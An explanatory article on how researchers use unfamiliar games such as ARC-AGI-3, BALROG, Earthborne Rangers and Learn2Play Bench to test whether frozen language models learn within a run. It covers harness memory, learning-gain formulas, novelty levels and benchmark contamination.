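# Novel games as tests of whether frozen language models learn during a run

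## Frozen models, game runs and the question they are meant to settle

A large language model is a program that takes in text and writes more text in reply. Its abilities depend on its weights, billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training on vast amounts of writing, code and practice problems. After release, the weights normally stay the same, even if the model talks with someone for an hour or plays a game for a week. A model whose weights no longer change is called a frozen model, and almost every language model that people use today is one.

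A frozen model can still act on something it met five minutes ago, because the text of the last five minutes may be part of what it reads before each reply. How far this can take it is in dispute. Researchers try to find out by having models play games, and they prefer games that the models did not meet in training, where a remembered walkthrough cannot supply the answer. Most of the evidence comes from these:

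- NetHack is an old and very hard dungeon game that lays out a new dungeon each time someone plays it, and people take years to master it.
- BALROG, which Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) introduced in a paper of the same name, is a suite that puts NetHack together with five easier games, from fetching coloured objects in a grid to a puzzle game whose rules the player changes by pushing words around.
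- ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of 135 small puzzle games that come with no instructions and no stated goal, which the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds AI tests, describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).
- Earthborne Rangers is a little-known card-based board game about exploring a wilderness, which a research institute has models play many times over with the rulebook at hand, as Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) explains.
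- Learn2Play Bench is a set of 20 text games that Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote from scratch with hidden and sometimes perverse rules (in one, stealing a colleague's lunch earns a promotion and hard work does not).
- Pokémon, the long-running series about catching and training creatures, is the familiar case, since players have been publishing guides to it for decades.

### One turn at a time

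A language model cannot act on a game directly, so it needs a layer of software, which researchers call the harness, to connect them. The harness determines which tools the model can use, what carries over from one request to the next and how much of the past the model can read. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives a similar definition.

A turn begins when the harness sends the model an observation describing the game's current state. The model writes a reply that names an action, often after long private reasoning. The harness extracts the action from the reply, performs it in the game and sends back the new state as the next observation. People finish an ARC-AGI-3 game in a few hundred moves, while a winning game of NetHack can take hundreds of thousands.

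In ARC-AGI-3, the model observes a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. It acts by pressing a key, undoing a move or clicking on one cell, and the game does not advance while the model works. The instructions in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper are five short sentences, and the last matters most here: "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." BALROG gives the model more help. Its harness first provides the rules and a list of available actions, then describes each state in words (a wall five steps ahead, say), adding a map in keyboard characters for NetHack. If the model names an action that does not exist, the harness reports the error and makes a default move instead, such as a step north.

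The model computes each reply from its weights and the text sent with that request, and keeps nothing afterwards. That text is the context, and its maximum length is the context window. For the model to use information from turn 12 in its reply at turn 200, the context at turn 200 must include turn 12 or something the system made from it. A human player can carry this information in memory, but a model depends on the harness to include it in the context.

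A playthrough is one play of a game, from the start until the game ends or the player is defeated. A run is one evaluation from a clean start to its end, and it may contain many playthroughs. Epoch AI, for example, allows 10 or 30 playthroughs of the opening part of Earthborne Rangers within one run. Li and colleagues allow five or ten per run, depending on the game, and do three separate runs, none of which has access to the others. They call a playthrough an "episode" and a run a "trial". Even a single playthrough can leave room for learning, as in ARC-AGI-3, where the later levels of a game combine mechanics that the earlier ones introduced.

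### Why the weights stay fixed

The model could instead be trained further while it plays, but Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, list the drawbacks: this requires training machinery, risks catastrophic forgetting, and calls for new evaluation and safety checks after each update. They work for a company that sells memory systems for frozen models, so they have a reason to stress these drawbacks, but *Memento-Skills* (2026) also says that most such systems run on frozen models because of the cost and complexity of updates.

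Catastrophic forgetting occurs when training on new material damages what a model could do before. *TFGN* (2026), which proposes a way around the problem, gives an example in which researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on prose, then Python code, then mathematics. When they then gave it a prose prompt, it answered with Python source code.

In *Workspace Optimization* (2026), Sarafian, Kaplun and colleagues at NVIDIA point out that retraining is too slow for a player that has to adapt within a single game, and that developers often reach the model only through its maker's online service and cannot access its weights. The game also provides little training data, because the player passes through each state at most once and rarely gets a reward, so each success is a single noisy example. Even the game-learning programs that need the least data take thousands of steps to predict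 well, while ARC-AGI-3 requires competence after dozens.

Developers update their models centrally, at intervals of weeks to months, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026). *TFGN* puts the new material for a leading model at around a trillion tokens (a token is a short word or a piece of one). Each update produces another frozen model, which arrives long after the game is over.

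Some experiments let a model change its own weights. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes one in which Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues let an open model edit some of its 27 billion weights. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or made edits that broke them, and the newspaper found no independent replication. The experiment did not involve games, and the systems in the game tests are frozen.

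### Where new information can sit

Whatever a frozen model picks up during a run must therefore sit outside the weights. Sarafian and colleagues write the process as a loop. Let Wₜ stand for what the system has written for itself by turn t, its working theories and programs, and Dₜ for the record of what it has seen and done. Then:

aₜ = Act(Wₜ, Dₜ)
eₜ = Evaluate(Wₜ, Dₜ₊₁)
Wₜ₊₁ = Update(Wₜ, eₜ)

The system chooses an action aₜ based on its writings and its record. When the next observation arrives, it compares the outcome with what it expected, which gives the feedback eₜ, and revises its writings accordingly. The weights are used in the computation, but no step changes them. In practice, the writings and the record can be stored in five places, which lose information in different ways.

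The simplest place for a frozen model to keep what it has seen is its context. The harness leaves every observation and reply there, and the record is complete as long as it fits, but in games it soon stops fitting. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a limit of 175,000 characters in the test's official harness, beyond which the oldest messages are dropped. One ARC-AGI-3 frame has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, at most 42 frames fit. A model several levels into a game has then lost what it saw in the first level, except for anything its recent replies restate. BALROG's standard setting keeps only 16 observations. Context windows have grown much larger, to between 2 and 10 million tokens by the count in *TFGN*, but longer ones cost more to run, and a NetHack game could fill those too.

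Compaction replaces the older part of a long context with something shorter, either a summary or an encoded state that only the provider's systems can read. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes it in its developer documentation as distilling the window into a high-fidelity summary that lets work continue with little loss. How much is lost is unsettled. Tablan and colleagues cite a measurement by Zahn and Chana in which compaction lost 60% of the facts and silently dropped constraints on behaviour. This makes compaction awkward in a game whose rules are still unclear, because the model has to decide what to keep before it knows which details will matter. It could easily leave out a tile that did nothing on level two but matters later.

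Notes are text that the model writes during a run to read later in the same run. ARC Prize's standard harness relies on them, and the model decides what to carry forward. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which examines a model that OpenAI released in September 2026, includes the note "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the player's position, empty hands and direction. A version of Claude that played Pokémon kept running tallies in this way over thousands of steps, according to *Common Strategies for Context Management*. Notes in a separate file, including mistaken ones, remain available after the context fills up. However, the model must judge at the time what to write down, and must later look for it in the right place.

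Saved reasoning is the private reasoning a model produces before it replies. OpenAI found that the official ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded this reasoning after each action, so its model could see its earlier moves and some brief remarks but not the plans behind them, and had to work out the game again every turn. OpenAI was explaining away a poor score on someone else's test, but the mechanism it describes is straightforward. A harness can keep the reasoning if the provider offers a way to do so. The reasoning then shares the limited context window with everything else, and compaction will eventually shorten it.

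Finally, a model with access to a computer can store what it has found out as code. ARC Prize observed GPT-6 Astra doing this in a maze-like game with guards. The model began with a program for finding routes, then added programs for combat, for moving patrols, and for checking its predictions against what the game did. Small models can also play this way. ARC Prize (2026) gave the first milestone prize in its ARC-AGI-3 competition to "The Duck", by Tufa Labs, in which a small open model handles each game as a programming exercise in a live Python session.

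Sarafian and colleagues illustrate the difference between notes and code with the example of a door that opens when the player steps on a blue tile. A system that keeps notes writes this down for later. A system that keeps code corrects the rule in its working program of the game, and can then replay earlier moves through the program to see whether the correction breaks anything. Code also remains available after the context fills up, but it holds only the rules the model managed to state exactly, and it is useless if the model no longer has any sign that the file exists.

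All five places are cleared when the run ends. An evaluator who copied the notes into the next test would in effect be extending the same run. People meet the same limit outside the laboratory. In an example from Tablan and colleagues, an assistant that works out a difficult request today starts from nothing when the request comes back tomorrow.

### The dispute, and why unseen games bear on it

Some researchers and commentators hold that systems without continual learning, the ability of a single model to go on learning while in use, cannot become competent in situations that their training did not prepare them for. Others hold that stronger models use context and notes well enough to do so. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, debated this in a February 2026 interview. Patel said that his video editors spend months learning his tastes and his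 audience's, and he doubted that AI would change the world hugely without the ability to learn on the job in this way. Amodei answered that broad training together with learning from context "may just be enough". He called learning from context a somewhat weaker and shorter-lived version of what people do on the job, and estimated that a person would need days or weeks to read a million words of context. They also disagreed about what to conclude from programming, where models already do well. Patel considered it a special case, because a codebase is a written memory that most jobs lack. Amodei thought it showed that a model can learn by reading what a new employee would need six months to absorb. He also said that Anthropic was working on continual learning and might solve it within a year or two.

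A game that training did not cover looks like a fair test between the two camps. When a model improves at a familiar task, Li and colleagues argue, an observer cannot tell whether it found out something new or recovered something already in its weights. If the rules appear nowhere in the training data, the model cannot recover them. The first camp should then expect a frozen model to stay about as good or bad as it was at the start, and the second should expect it to improve as observations accumulate. Games are also scored automatically and allow a direct comparison with people, who mostly cope by pressing buttons, watching what changes and forming a rough theory. Epoch AI adds that the models should start out weak at the chosen game and that nothing obvious should stop them from improving.

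Novel games are an imperfect test of whether a model learns during a run. No game is new in every respect, and models bring to ARC-AGI-3 strong expectations from other video games about what objects mean and what counts as winning. Sarafian and colleagues observe that these expectations allow fast progress when they fit the game, but that when they don't, each further action reinforces the wrong interpretation. A good first attempt may therefore owe much to training, and only a comparison between earlier and later play can isolate what the model learned during the run. The harness also affects the results. A model that loses its early observations to a character limit may look unable to learn, while one with a programming environment has help that ARC Prize's human testers, who had no scratch pad, did not have. Whatever the harness, an ARC-AGI-3 game has fixed, deterministic rules and is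 over in a few hundred moves, whereas Patel's editors learn over months from someone whose tastes nobody has written down.

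## What counts as learning within a run

A frozen model learns within a run when information it gathered earlier in that run improves its later play. The improvement belongs to the whole system, which consists of the model, its context, its notes and its code. The main difficulty with this definition is its causal requirement, because play can improve, or be good from the start, for reasons unrelated to anything the system discovered.

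An ideal experiment would stop the system at turn t and continue the game with two copies of it. One copy keeps everything the system has gathered since the run began, and the other loses it. Let K(t) be the average score that the first copy goes on to reach and W(t) the average score of the wiped copy. Then

L(t) = K(t) − W(t)

is what the system has learned by turn t, in points. Evaluators can't quite run this experiment, because a model that loses its history halfway through a dungeon no longer knows where it is, and that alone would cost it points. Wiping between playthroughs is easier. Li and colleagues include such a control in their tests. It keeps the conversation during a playthrough and discards it before the next one begins, and with all three models they tried its scores stayed about level or fell.

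### Good scores with other causes

The weights already contain a lot of information about games. A model that chooses a water creature against a fire creature on the first turn of a Pokémon battle is drawing on its training, and it would make the same move if its history were erased.

A strong model can also work out a lot from the first screen. If the screen shows a small figure, a wall with a gap and a loose block of the same shape as the gap, the model may guess the goal before it makes a move. The model has seen one observation from the run, but its play has not improved yet, so this is first-attempt skill, meaning how well a system plays before it has any experience of the game.

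Blind search means trying things until one works. To guard against it, ARC-AGI-3's designers ran random players on their games for up to a million steps and required that every level after the first remain unbeaten. The first level is easier on purpose. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that in one public game, random play wins the first level once in 355 attempts. A random player would therefore have about an even chance of winning at least once in 250 attempts, but it would have learned nothing, because its chance on the next attempt would still be 1 in 355.

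Luck also affects scores. One NetHack dungeon may have a good weapon near the entrance and the next may have none, so a player's score can double from one game to the next without any learning.

Finally, people can put advice into the harness. ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 4.6 on a variant of one ARC-AGI-3 game, and it scored 0.0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one built by a Duke University team. On another game the same model scored 0.0% with and without the harness. ARC Prize attributes the jump to a handcrafted strategy, but the Duke harness also let the model search its own history with Python code, which would help any learner. The two scores alone can't separate these effects. ARC Prize also published a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying moves that humans made, which clearly isn't learning.

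### Three hard cases

A model might make three moves in a game without instructions, recognise a kind of puzzle it knows well, and play expertly from then on. Wang, Wu and Xu (2025), in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, built an agent that comes close to this. They gave it no rules, only a list of possible actions and a reward at the end for winning, and they describe its starting state as "tabula rasa". But the games were Minesweeper, Frozen Lake (crossing ice without falling into a hole) and Sokoban (pushing crates onto marked squares). The agent runs on a language model whose training data probably included explanations of all three, since they are common on the web.

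Under the definition, the model that recognises the puzzle has learned something. Its three moves produced information, and a copy without that information would play worse. What it learned, though, is which game it is in, and training supplied the rest. A very small amount of learning can thus have a very large effect on the score. This is why the rules of the game need to be unfamiliar as well. (Wang and colleagues also trained their agent's weights between playthroughs, so it was not frozen. Its 54% success rate in Minesweeper beat the 26% of a model that had the rules from the start, but that model had no such training, and the comparison doesn't isolate what the discovered rules were worth.)

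The second case is a graph search that remembers visited states. Blind Squirrel, which took second place in a 2025 preview competition for ARC-AGI-3, built a graph of the screens it had seen and the moves that led from one to another. *ARC-AGI-3* groups it with the winning entry as a search that covered as many actions as possible to find a winning combination by chance. But its memory sets it apart from a random player. If a level has 355 equally likely move sequences and only one wins, a searcher that never repeats itself has a 1 in 355 chance on its first try and a 1 in 55 chance after 300 failures. Information from the run has improved its play, so it has learned.

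However, its knowledge applies to only one level and is useless on the next. Some language models behave similarly. In one of the games by Li and colleagues, the player picks dishes for a king with hidden tastes, and the menu changes in every playthrough. GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, served the dish in the same menu position at all three banquets in three playthroughs, although the king had both accepted and rejected dishes from that position. Kimi K3, a larger open model, compared the accepted dishes, worked out that sourness didn't matter, and then tested temperature and salt. These findings are still useful when the menu changes. For this reason, half of the games in Learn2Play Bench change the layout, characters or objects between playthroughs, while the other half repeat the same instance.

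In the third case, a model receives a strategy guide. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the methods page for the board-game test, mentions one that recommends a specific deck and lists the steps to a high score. Epoch AI calls it an "answer sheet". A model that plays better after reading it has received information during the run, but someone else gathered that information, so the improvement doesn't count. The guide is still useful, because a model that plays well with it and badly after ten playthroughs without it can carry out a good strategy but has failed to find one.

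Rulebooks are harder to classify, because a player who looks up a rule mid-game is gathering information in the ordinary sense. Epoch AI lets models open the full rulebook at any time. The practical answer is to give every system the same rulebook, with and without practice, so that the rulebook's effect cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

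In AI, the idea that a test should examine how a system acquires skill goes back to François Chollet, who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring skill over a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how much the tasks require it to generalise. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks they weren't told about in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. A developer can make a system skilled at any known task with enough built-in knowledge or training data, but the resulting score is then weak evidence of how well the system would handle other tasks.

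Chollet also tried to put a number on generalisation. Let H(x) be the length of the shortest computer program that produces x, and H(x|y) the length of the shortest program that produces x when it already has y. For a given task, P is the shortest program that would have played the practice situations perfectly, and Q is the shortest one that plays the test situations well enough. The generalisation difficulty is

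GD = H(Q|P) / H(Q)

or roughly the share of the test solution that is still missing when the practice solution is in hand. If a game repeats exactly, a list of winning moves solves practice and test alike, and GD is practically zero. If the menu changes, the old list is no help, and GD rises unless the practice solution already contained the king's tastes. No algorithm can compute H in general, so the formula is of use in designing tests and not in scoring them.

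Chollet wanted a test to assume a short, explicit list of prior knowledge, close to what humans are born with, and wrote that systems with more extensive priors should not take it. Language models have more extensive priors because they are trained on a large part of the written record. Measuring learning within a run partly avoids this problem because it compares a model with itself.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient skill acquisition, though it accepts that such efficiency is one sign of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a benchmark built around one class of abstract puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for that class. Neither objection to the definition matters much here, because the question is only whether frozen models learn during a run.

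*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) raises a more serious objection for this purpose: Chollet's definition presupposes that learners progress at a constant rate, and they don't. If student A learns the first 90% of a subject quickly and then slows down, while student B starts slowly but is learning faster than A near the end, it is unclear which of them learns more efficiently. Chen wrongly says the definition assumes unlimited data, which Chollet regards as one way to game a test, but the crossing curves are still a real problem. One can reply that the comparison should hold the amount of practice fixed, as Chollet's two-system example does, but then the ranking is valid only for that amount. Tests with five and fifty playthroughs may produce different rankings without either being wrong.

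### Three formulas

A high score alone doesn't show that a system learned, since every cause described above also produces high scores. Li and colleagues found that the highest-scoring model in their games did not improve the most. Researchers therefore measure improvement separately.

The learning gain of Li and colleagues is the average score of the last playthroughs minus the average score of the first ones. With n playthroughs, and yₜ as the score on playthrough t averaged over three separate runs,

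LG = (yₙ₋ₖ₊₁ + … + yₙ)/k − (y₁ + … + yₖ)/k, where k = min(3, ⌊n/2⌋)

The brackets around n/2 mean rounding down, so k is 2 for five playthroughs and 3 for ten. To put the games on a common scale, they first divide each game's raw scores by a reference score, usually the best possible result, and multiply by 100.

Their learning slope is the slope of the straight line that best fits all the scores, in points per playthrough. With t̄ and ȳ as the averages of the playthrough numbers and of the scores,

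LS = Σ(t − t̄)(yₜ − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

Epoch AI uses an ablated learning score ("ablated" means that the experimenter has taken something away, in this case practice). A model normally gets ten playthroughs of Earthborne Rangers, and it knows that only the last two count and that the first eight are for learning. Separate runs allow just two playthroughs, with an instruction to score as high as possible immediately. With s for scores in the long run and r for scores in the short one,

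ALS = average of max(s₉, s₁₀) − average of max(r₁, r₂)

where both averages are over repeated runs.

Two imaginary agents show how the first two formulas work.

| Agent | Scores on playthroughs 1 to 5 | Mean | Learning gain | Learning slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70, 70, 71, 70, 70 | 70.2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 20, 30, 45, 55, 60 | 42.0 | 32.5 | 10.5 |

With five playthroughs, k is 2. B's first two scores average 25 and its last two average 57.5, a gain of 32.5. A's first and last pairs both average 70, so its gain is 0. For the slope, the playthrough numbers differ from their average by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the squares of these differences add up to 10. Multiplying B's scores by the same differences and adding the products gives −40 − 30 + 0 + 55 + 120 = 105, so B's slope is 105/10 = 10.5. A's products add up to 0, so its slope is 0. A scores higher in every playthrough and would be the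 better choice for winning the game tomorrow, but only B shows visible learning.

The table doesn't include all the data needed to calculate the ablated learning score. Suppose a fresh copy of B is told that it has only two playthroughs, and scores 25 and 35. The original B's best score in its last two playthroughs was 60, so its ablated learning score is 60 − 35 = 25, somewhat below its learning gain.

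### How the numbers mislead

All three measures shrink near the top of the scale. Earthborne Rangers has 21 objectives, so a model that reaches 19 without practice can gain at most two, however much it learns. Equal gains also cover different shares of the remaining distance. On a 100-point scale, going from 90 to 95 covers half of it, while going from 20 to 25 covers a sixteenth. In six of the 20 games by Li and colleagues, the maximum score is uncertain because the reference score is an estimate or only partly proven.

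Noise is a bigger worry, since long games are expensive and researchers run few of them. If A had got lucky and scored 75 on its last playthrough, its gain would have been 2.5 and its slope 1.0 without any learning. Li and colleagues' no-memory control suggests how large the problem is. In that control, Claude Opus 5 had a learning gain of −5.1, even though it could carry nothing from one playthrough to the next. Some of that may come from later instances being harder, but a gain of five points for another system would still be weak evidence of learning. Epoch AI now does five runs per setting. If the standard deviation between runs were three objectives, for example, the standard error of the difference between two settings would be about 1.9, and a learning score of two objectives would be hard to tell from zero.

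Taking the better of two playthroughs adds a subtler bias. If scores follow a bell curve, the better of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. If practice made a model more erratic, raising its standard deviation from one objective to three, its ablated score would rise by about 1.1 objectives even if its average play stayed the same.

A player who knows that only the end of a run counts may reasonably spend the early playthroughs exploring, which lowers the early scores and inflates both gain and slope. The ablated score avoids this because the short run gives the model no reason to hold back. Epoch AI could not do the same with its human players, who cannot unlearn a game, so it subtracted their best score in the first two playthroughs from their best in the final two. It acknowledges that this may overstate how much the humans learned, although it saw no sign in the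 transcripts that anyone had treated the early games as throwaways.

The ablated score also misses some learning. Models still take notes and compact their context during the short run, so whatever they learn in those two playthroughs becomes part of the baseline and isn't counted. Generality Labs, which Epoch AI hired to audit the test, suggested switching off notes or compaction. Epoch AI judged this impractical because the models compact several times within a single playthrough. Long runs can also hurt performance, for instance when a model fills its notes with mistaken conclusions and keeps acting on them. The score therefore measures the net effect of practice and can be negative.

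Learning that happens early is the easiest to miss. An agent C that understands the game after one playthrough might score 20, 60, 60, 60, 60. Its gain would be 20 and its slope 8.0, both lower than B's, although C would have reached B's final level three playthroughs sooner. An agent that worked everything out within its first playthrough might score 60 five times, with a gain and slope of zero. A's row of seventies could have come about this way too, and the table can't rule that out.

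Seeing this kind of learning requires looking within a playthrough. *ARC-AGI-3* measures it in people by counting moves. It estimates the fewest moves a player who already understood the game would need, subtracts that from the fewest anyone used on a first attempt, and treats the difference as the moves needed to explore and learn the mechanics. The first-attempt figure combines the best performance on each level, possibly by different people, so the difference understates how many extra moves any one of them needed to learn the game.

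Comparing a model's move counts across levels doesn't directly measure learning, because later levels are longer. In one public game, the first level takes fewer than five moves and the sixth takes about 50. ARC Prize instead bases its score on the ratio of the human move count to the model's on each level. But the humans were also learning as they played, so a model whose ratio stays constant through a game may be learning as fast as they did, or it may have started out knowing more than they did.

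## What makes a game unseen

Researchers call a game unseen when a particular model is unlikely to have encountered it in training, so a game can be unseen for one model and not for another. A game that was in no model's training data in March may be in the training data of a model released in September. Researchers differ on how much of the game must be unfamiliar to the model.

The mildest case is instance novelty, in which the map, layout or characters are new but the rules are public. In rule novelty, the player has to discover the rules by acting, although the genre may be familiar and the player may be told the goal. In the strongest case, the rules are new and the player isn't told the goal, so the player must also work out what counts as winning.

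*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) measured how much it matters whether a puzzle has a new rule or is only a new instance of an old one. It used puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, in which the solver infers from examples a hidden rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Each system worked through 200 different puzzles built on 25 rules, so it could not reuse a stored answer. It received one penalty point for each example it requested and each wrong answer, and 16 points for each puzzle it failed. One system wrote a Python program for each rule and ran it whenever that rule came back. With Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, this reduced the penalty on new puzzles with old rules by 65% compared with a version that stored nothing. On 100 puzzles with new rules, the reduction was 3%, which is within the noise.

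### Where each game falls

| Game | Map or instance | Rules | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon | The same in every copy, with public walkthroughs | Public | Public |
| NetHack | New in every playthrough | Public, and in the prompt | Public |
| The other BALROG games | New in nearly every playthrough | In the prompt | In the prompt |
| Earthborne Rangers | The same opening part, with the map supplied | Obscure, but supplied | Stated |
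| Learn2Play Bench | Repeats in half the games, changes in the other half | Hidden | Stated |
| ARC-AGI-3 | New | Hidden | Hidden |

Pokémon is the least novel of these games. Its battles involve chance, but the towns, routes and opponents are the same for everyone, and guides list them in order. A model that remembers a guide has little left to discover, though it still has to read the screen and follow a plan for thousands of moves.

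NetHack and the other BALROG games are not unseen in the strict sense. NetHack changes its dungeon and shuffles what objects look like, so a healing potion may be ruby in one game and murky in the next. The player has to learn something in each playthrough, but only which of several well-documented possibilities applies. Paglieri and colleagues argue that simple memorisation will rarely solve BALROG, because an agent is unlikely to meet the same instance twice. An agent therefore can't rely on memorised routes, but it can still use memorised rules, and the BALROG harness states the rules in the first prompt anyway. Even Baba Is AI, the puzzle game in which the player rewrites the rules, is based on a popular commercial game and displays its current rules on the board.

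Games a model has read about can still test whether it can explore places it has never been, manage food and equipment, and plan several steps ahead. They also test whether it acts on what it knows. Paglieri and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, often died in NetHack from eating rotten food, although it correctly called rotten food very dangerous when asked. Ignorance can't explain this failure. A rising score is harder to interpret, since better recall, better planning and better learning would each produce one. Paglieri and colleagues say that Baba Is AI, MiniHack (a set of small NetHack-based tasks) and NetHack require, among other skills, working out how the environment behaves, but a model that has read the guides is partly remembering this.

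A release date after a model's knowledge cutoff (the date at which its training data ends) is some evidence that a game is unseen. OpenAI points to a demonstration by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's cutoff. The training data probably didn't include a guide to it. But the game is a sequel, and players had been publishing strategy for the first Slay the Spire for years, so the training data already covered this kind of game well.

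Earthborne Rangers fits the scale badly. Epoch AI chose it partly because it is obscure, so training has probably taught models little about it, but models are given the rulebook, a card database and the map of locations, so no rule is hidden. The player has to work out strategy, such as which deck to build and when an obstacle is worth removing. Epoch AI estimates that people need a couple of hours of effortful play to absorb the rules and possibly dozens of playthroughs to master the game. It therefore tests learning through practice more than discovering rules.

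Learn2Play Bench hides its rules but gives the player a goal and a list of valid actions. Li and colleagues wrote new games because they distrusted the existing ones. Two of them had earlier worked on a test of repeated play on Jericho, a collection of old text adventures whose text is public and may be in the training data. ARC-AGI-3 is new, but they point out that its scores also depend on how well a model handles visual material.

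Li and colleagues' own games are new to different degrees. In Plague, the player finds people who carry a disease without symptoms by watching how it spreads, and in Butterfly, the player infers laws of inheritance in order to breed particular combinations. A model already knows a lot about epidemics and genetics, so it mainly has to discover which version of a familiar mechanism the game uses. Deliberately perverse rules are a stricter test. When stealing lunch earns the promotion, a model that follows its expectations makes the wrong move, and only the game's feedback can correct it. But a perverse rule may no longer be new to models trained after its publication, and Li and colleagues describe this one in their paper.

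ARC-AGI-3 withholds the most, because players have to work out the goal as well as the rules.

### How ARC-AGI-3's designers build and check novelty

*ARC-AGI-3* describes the short list of things a player may assume, which psychologists call core knowledge. Objects hold together, move, collide and can hide behind one another. Shapes have symmetries, insides and outsides. Things fall and bounce, and some objects pursue goals. The games' designers exclude whatever a player would have to learn from a culture, such as letters, numbers, pictures of keys or flowers, and the convention that green means go. Each game has a four-character code, such as ls20, and the designers withhold its informal name because the name could give away the goal.

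They also require each game to differ from existing video games and from the rest of the collection. For the comparison within the collection they have a practical test. Suppose the programs that solve games A and B separately have lengths a and b, and a single program that solves both has length c. The designers consider the two games too similar if

c ≤ (a + b) / 2

that is, if the joint program is at least 50% shorter than the two separate programs put together. If each separate program takes 300 lines, the pair fails when 300 lines are enough for both.

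This test is lenient. If two games each need a 300-line program and the programs share 240 lines, the joint program takes 240 + 60 + 60 = 360 lines. The pair passes, although a player who had mastered one game would have a large head start on the other. A program that solves both games also solves each one, so if a and b are the shortest possible lengths, c is at least as large as the larger of them, and so at least their average. The pair could then fail only if a, b and c were all equal. Real programs are longer than they need to be, so in practice the test catches somewhat more than this, but it mostly removes near-duplicates.

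The programs don't compare the games with existing video games, so the designers rely on judgement for that. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which draws on 160 replays and reasoning traces, found that the two models kept explaining the new games as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong and others. GPT-5.5 took ls20, a game about key combinations, for Breakout, in which a ball knocks out bricks. These resemblances mostly hurt the models, because they spent moves testing mechanics that the game didn't have. Knowing Breakout doesn't help in ls20, so the games do differ from the famous ones in the way that matters for the test.

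The last protection is secrecy. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, and ARC Prize treats them only as a demonstration. Another 55 are semi-private. ARC Prize uses them to test commercial models through their makers' online services and accepts a small risk of leaks. The remaining 55 are fully private and are used in the prize competition. ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 successor to the grid puzzles, had about ten public tasks for every private one, whereas ARC-AGI-3 has more than four private games for every public one. The designers also made the private games more varied in their mechanics, with little overlap with the public ones. One prize winner told ARC Prize that results on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard results.

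The private games are also harder than the public ones, so a lower score on them doesn't by itself show that a model memorised the public games. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the official leaderboard, a gap that either memorisation or the difference in difficulty could produce.

### How a game stops being new

ARC Prize distinguishes two ways a test can lose its novelty. In task-specific overfitting, someone prepares a system using knowledge of the exact games it will face. In domain-specific overfitting, someone prepares it for games of that type, for example by training it on many imitations. Keeping the test games hidden protects well against the first but only partly against the second.

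Researchers usually check for memorised games by comparing dates, but they use different ones. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, uses the model's release date. GPT-5.6 Sol completed every level of the public games in his tests, but because the model came out after the games did, he claims only that it has saturated the public set. *Schema* (2026), a paper on an agent that writes programs to model unfamiliar games, uses the training cutoff, and notes that models whose training data ends before the public release still reach at most 30% in the official basic harness. The cutoff is the better criterion in principle, since a model can come out months after its data was collected. It can still fail, because ARC Prize released three games in a preview in July 2025, well before the full launch in March 2026, and a stated cutoff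 may not cover the practice tasks that a developer builds for later stages of training. Rodionov's caution seems right for any score on the public games.

Training on tasks that resemble the test is harder to detect, because the model needn't have seen any test item. In the method ARC Prize describes, a developer has a model generate new tasks in the style of the test and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, trains on the reasoning behind the correct ones and repeats the process. After millions of tasks, the training data covers the range of possible tasks so densely that any hidden task closely resembles some of the training tasks.

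*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) recounts how competitors have openly used parts of this recipe on the older grid puzzles. Re-ARC wrote a generator for each public training puzzle, which gives unlimited new instances of known rules. BARC had a language model write new generators modelled on existing ones, which also produced new rules. NVARC, an NVIDIA team that won the 2025 competition, trained on 3.26 million samples, though it also kept training its model on the examples in each test puzzle. The paper's own generator accepts a rule only if the rule's output on a fixed set of grids differs from that of every other rule. Rules that pass this check can still be similar, so a developer can produce many technically distinct puzzles that all teach much the same thing.

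Nobody outside the companies knows whether anything similar happened with the leading commercial models. ARC Prize believes it did for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, "either incidentally or intentionally", and cites a detail from its testing of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive the puzzles as grids of digits, and ARC's software displays each digit as a colour. ARC Prize's prompt mentioned neither the name of the test nor the colours, yet the model's reasoning included "Target is Green (3)" and "Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid", and both pairings match ARC's code.

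This is good evidence that ARC material was in the training data. Even a model that knew ARC's ten colours but paired them with the ten digits at random would get both right only once in 90 attempts. The code is also specific to ARC. In the standard colour code for computer terminals, 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan.

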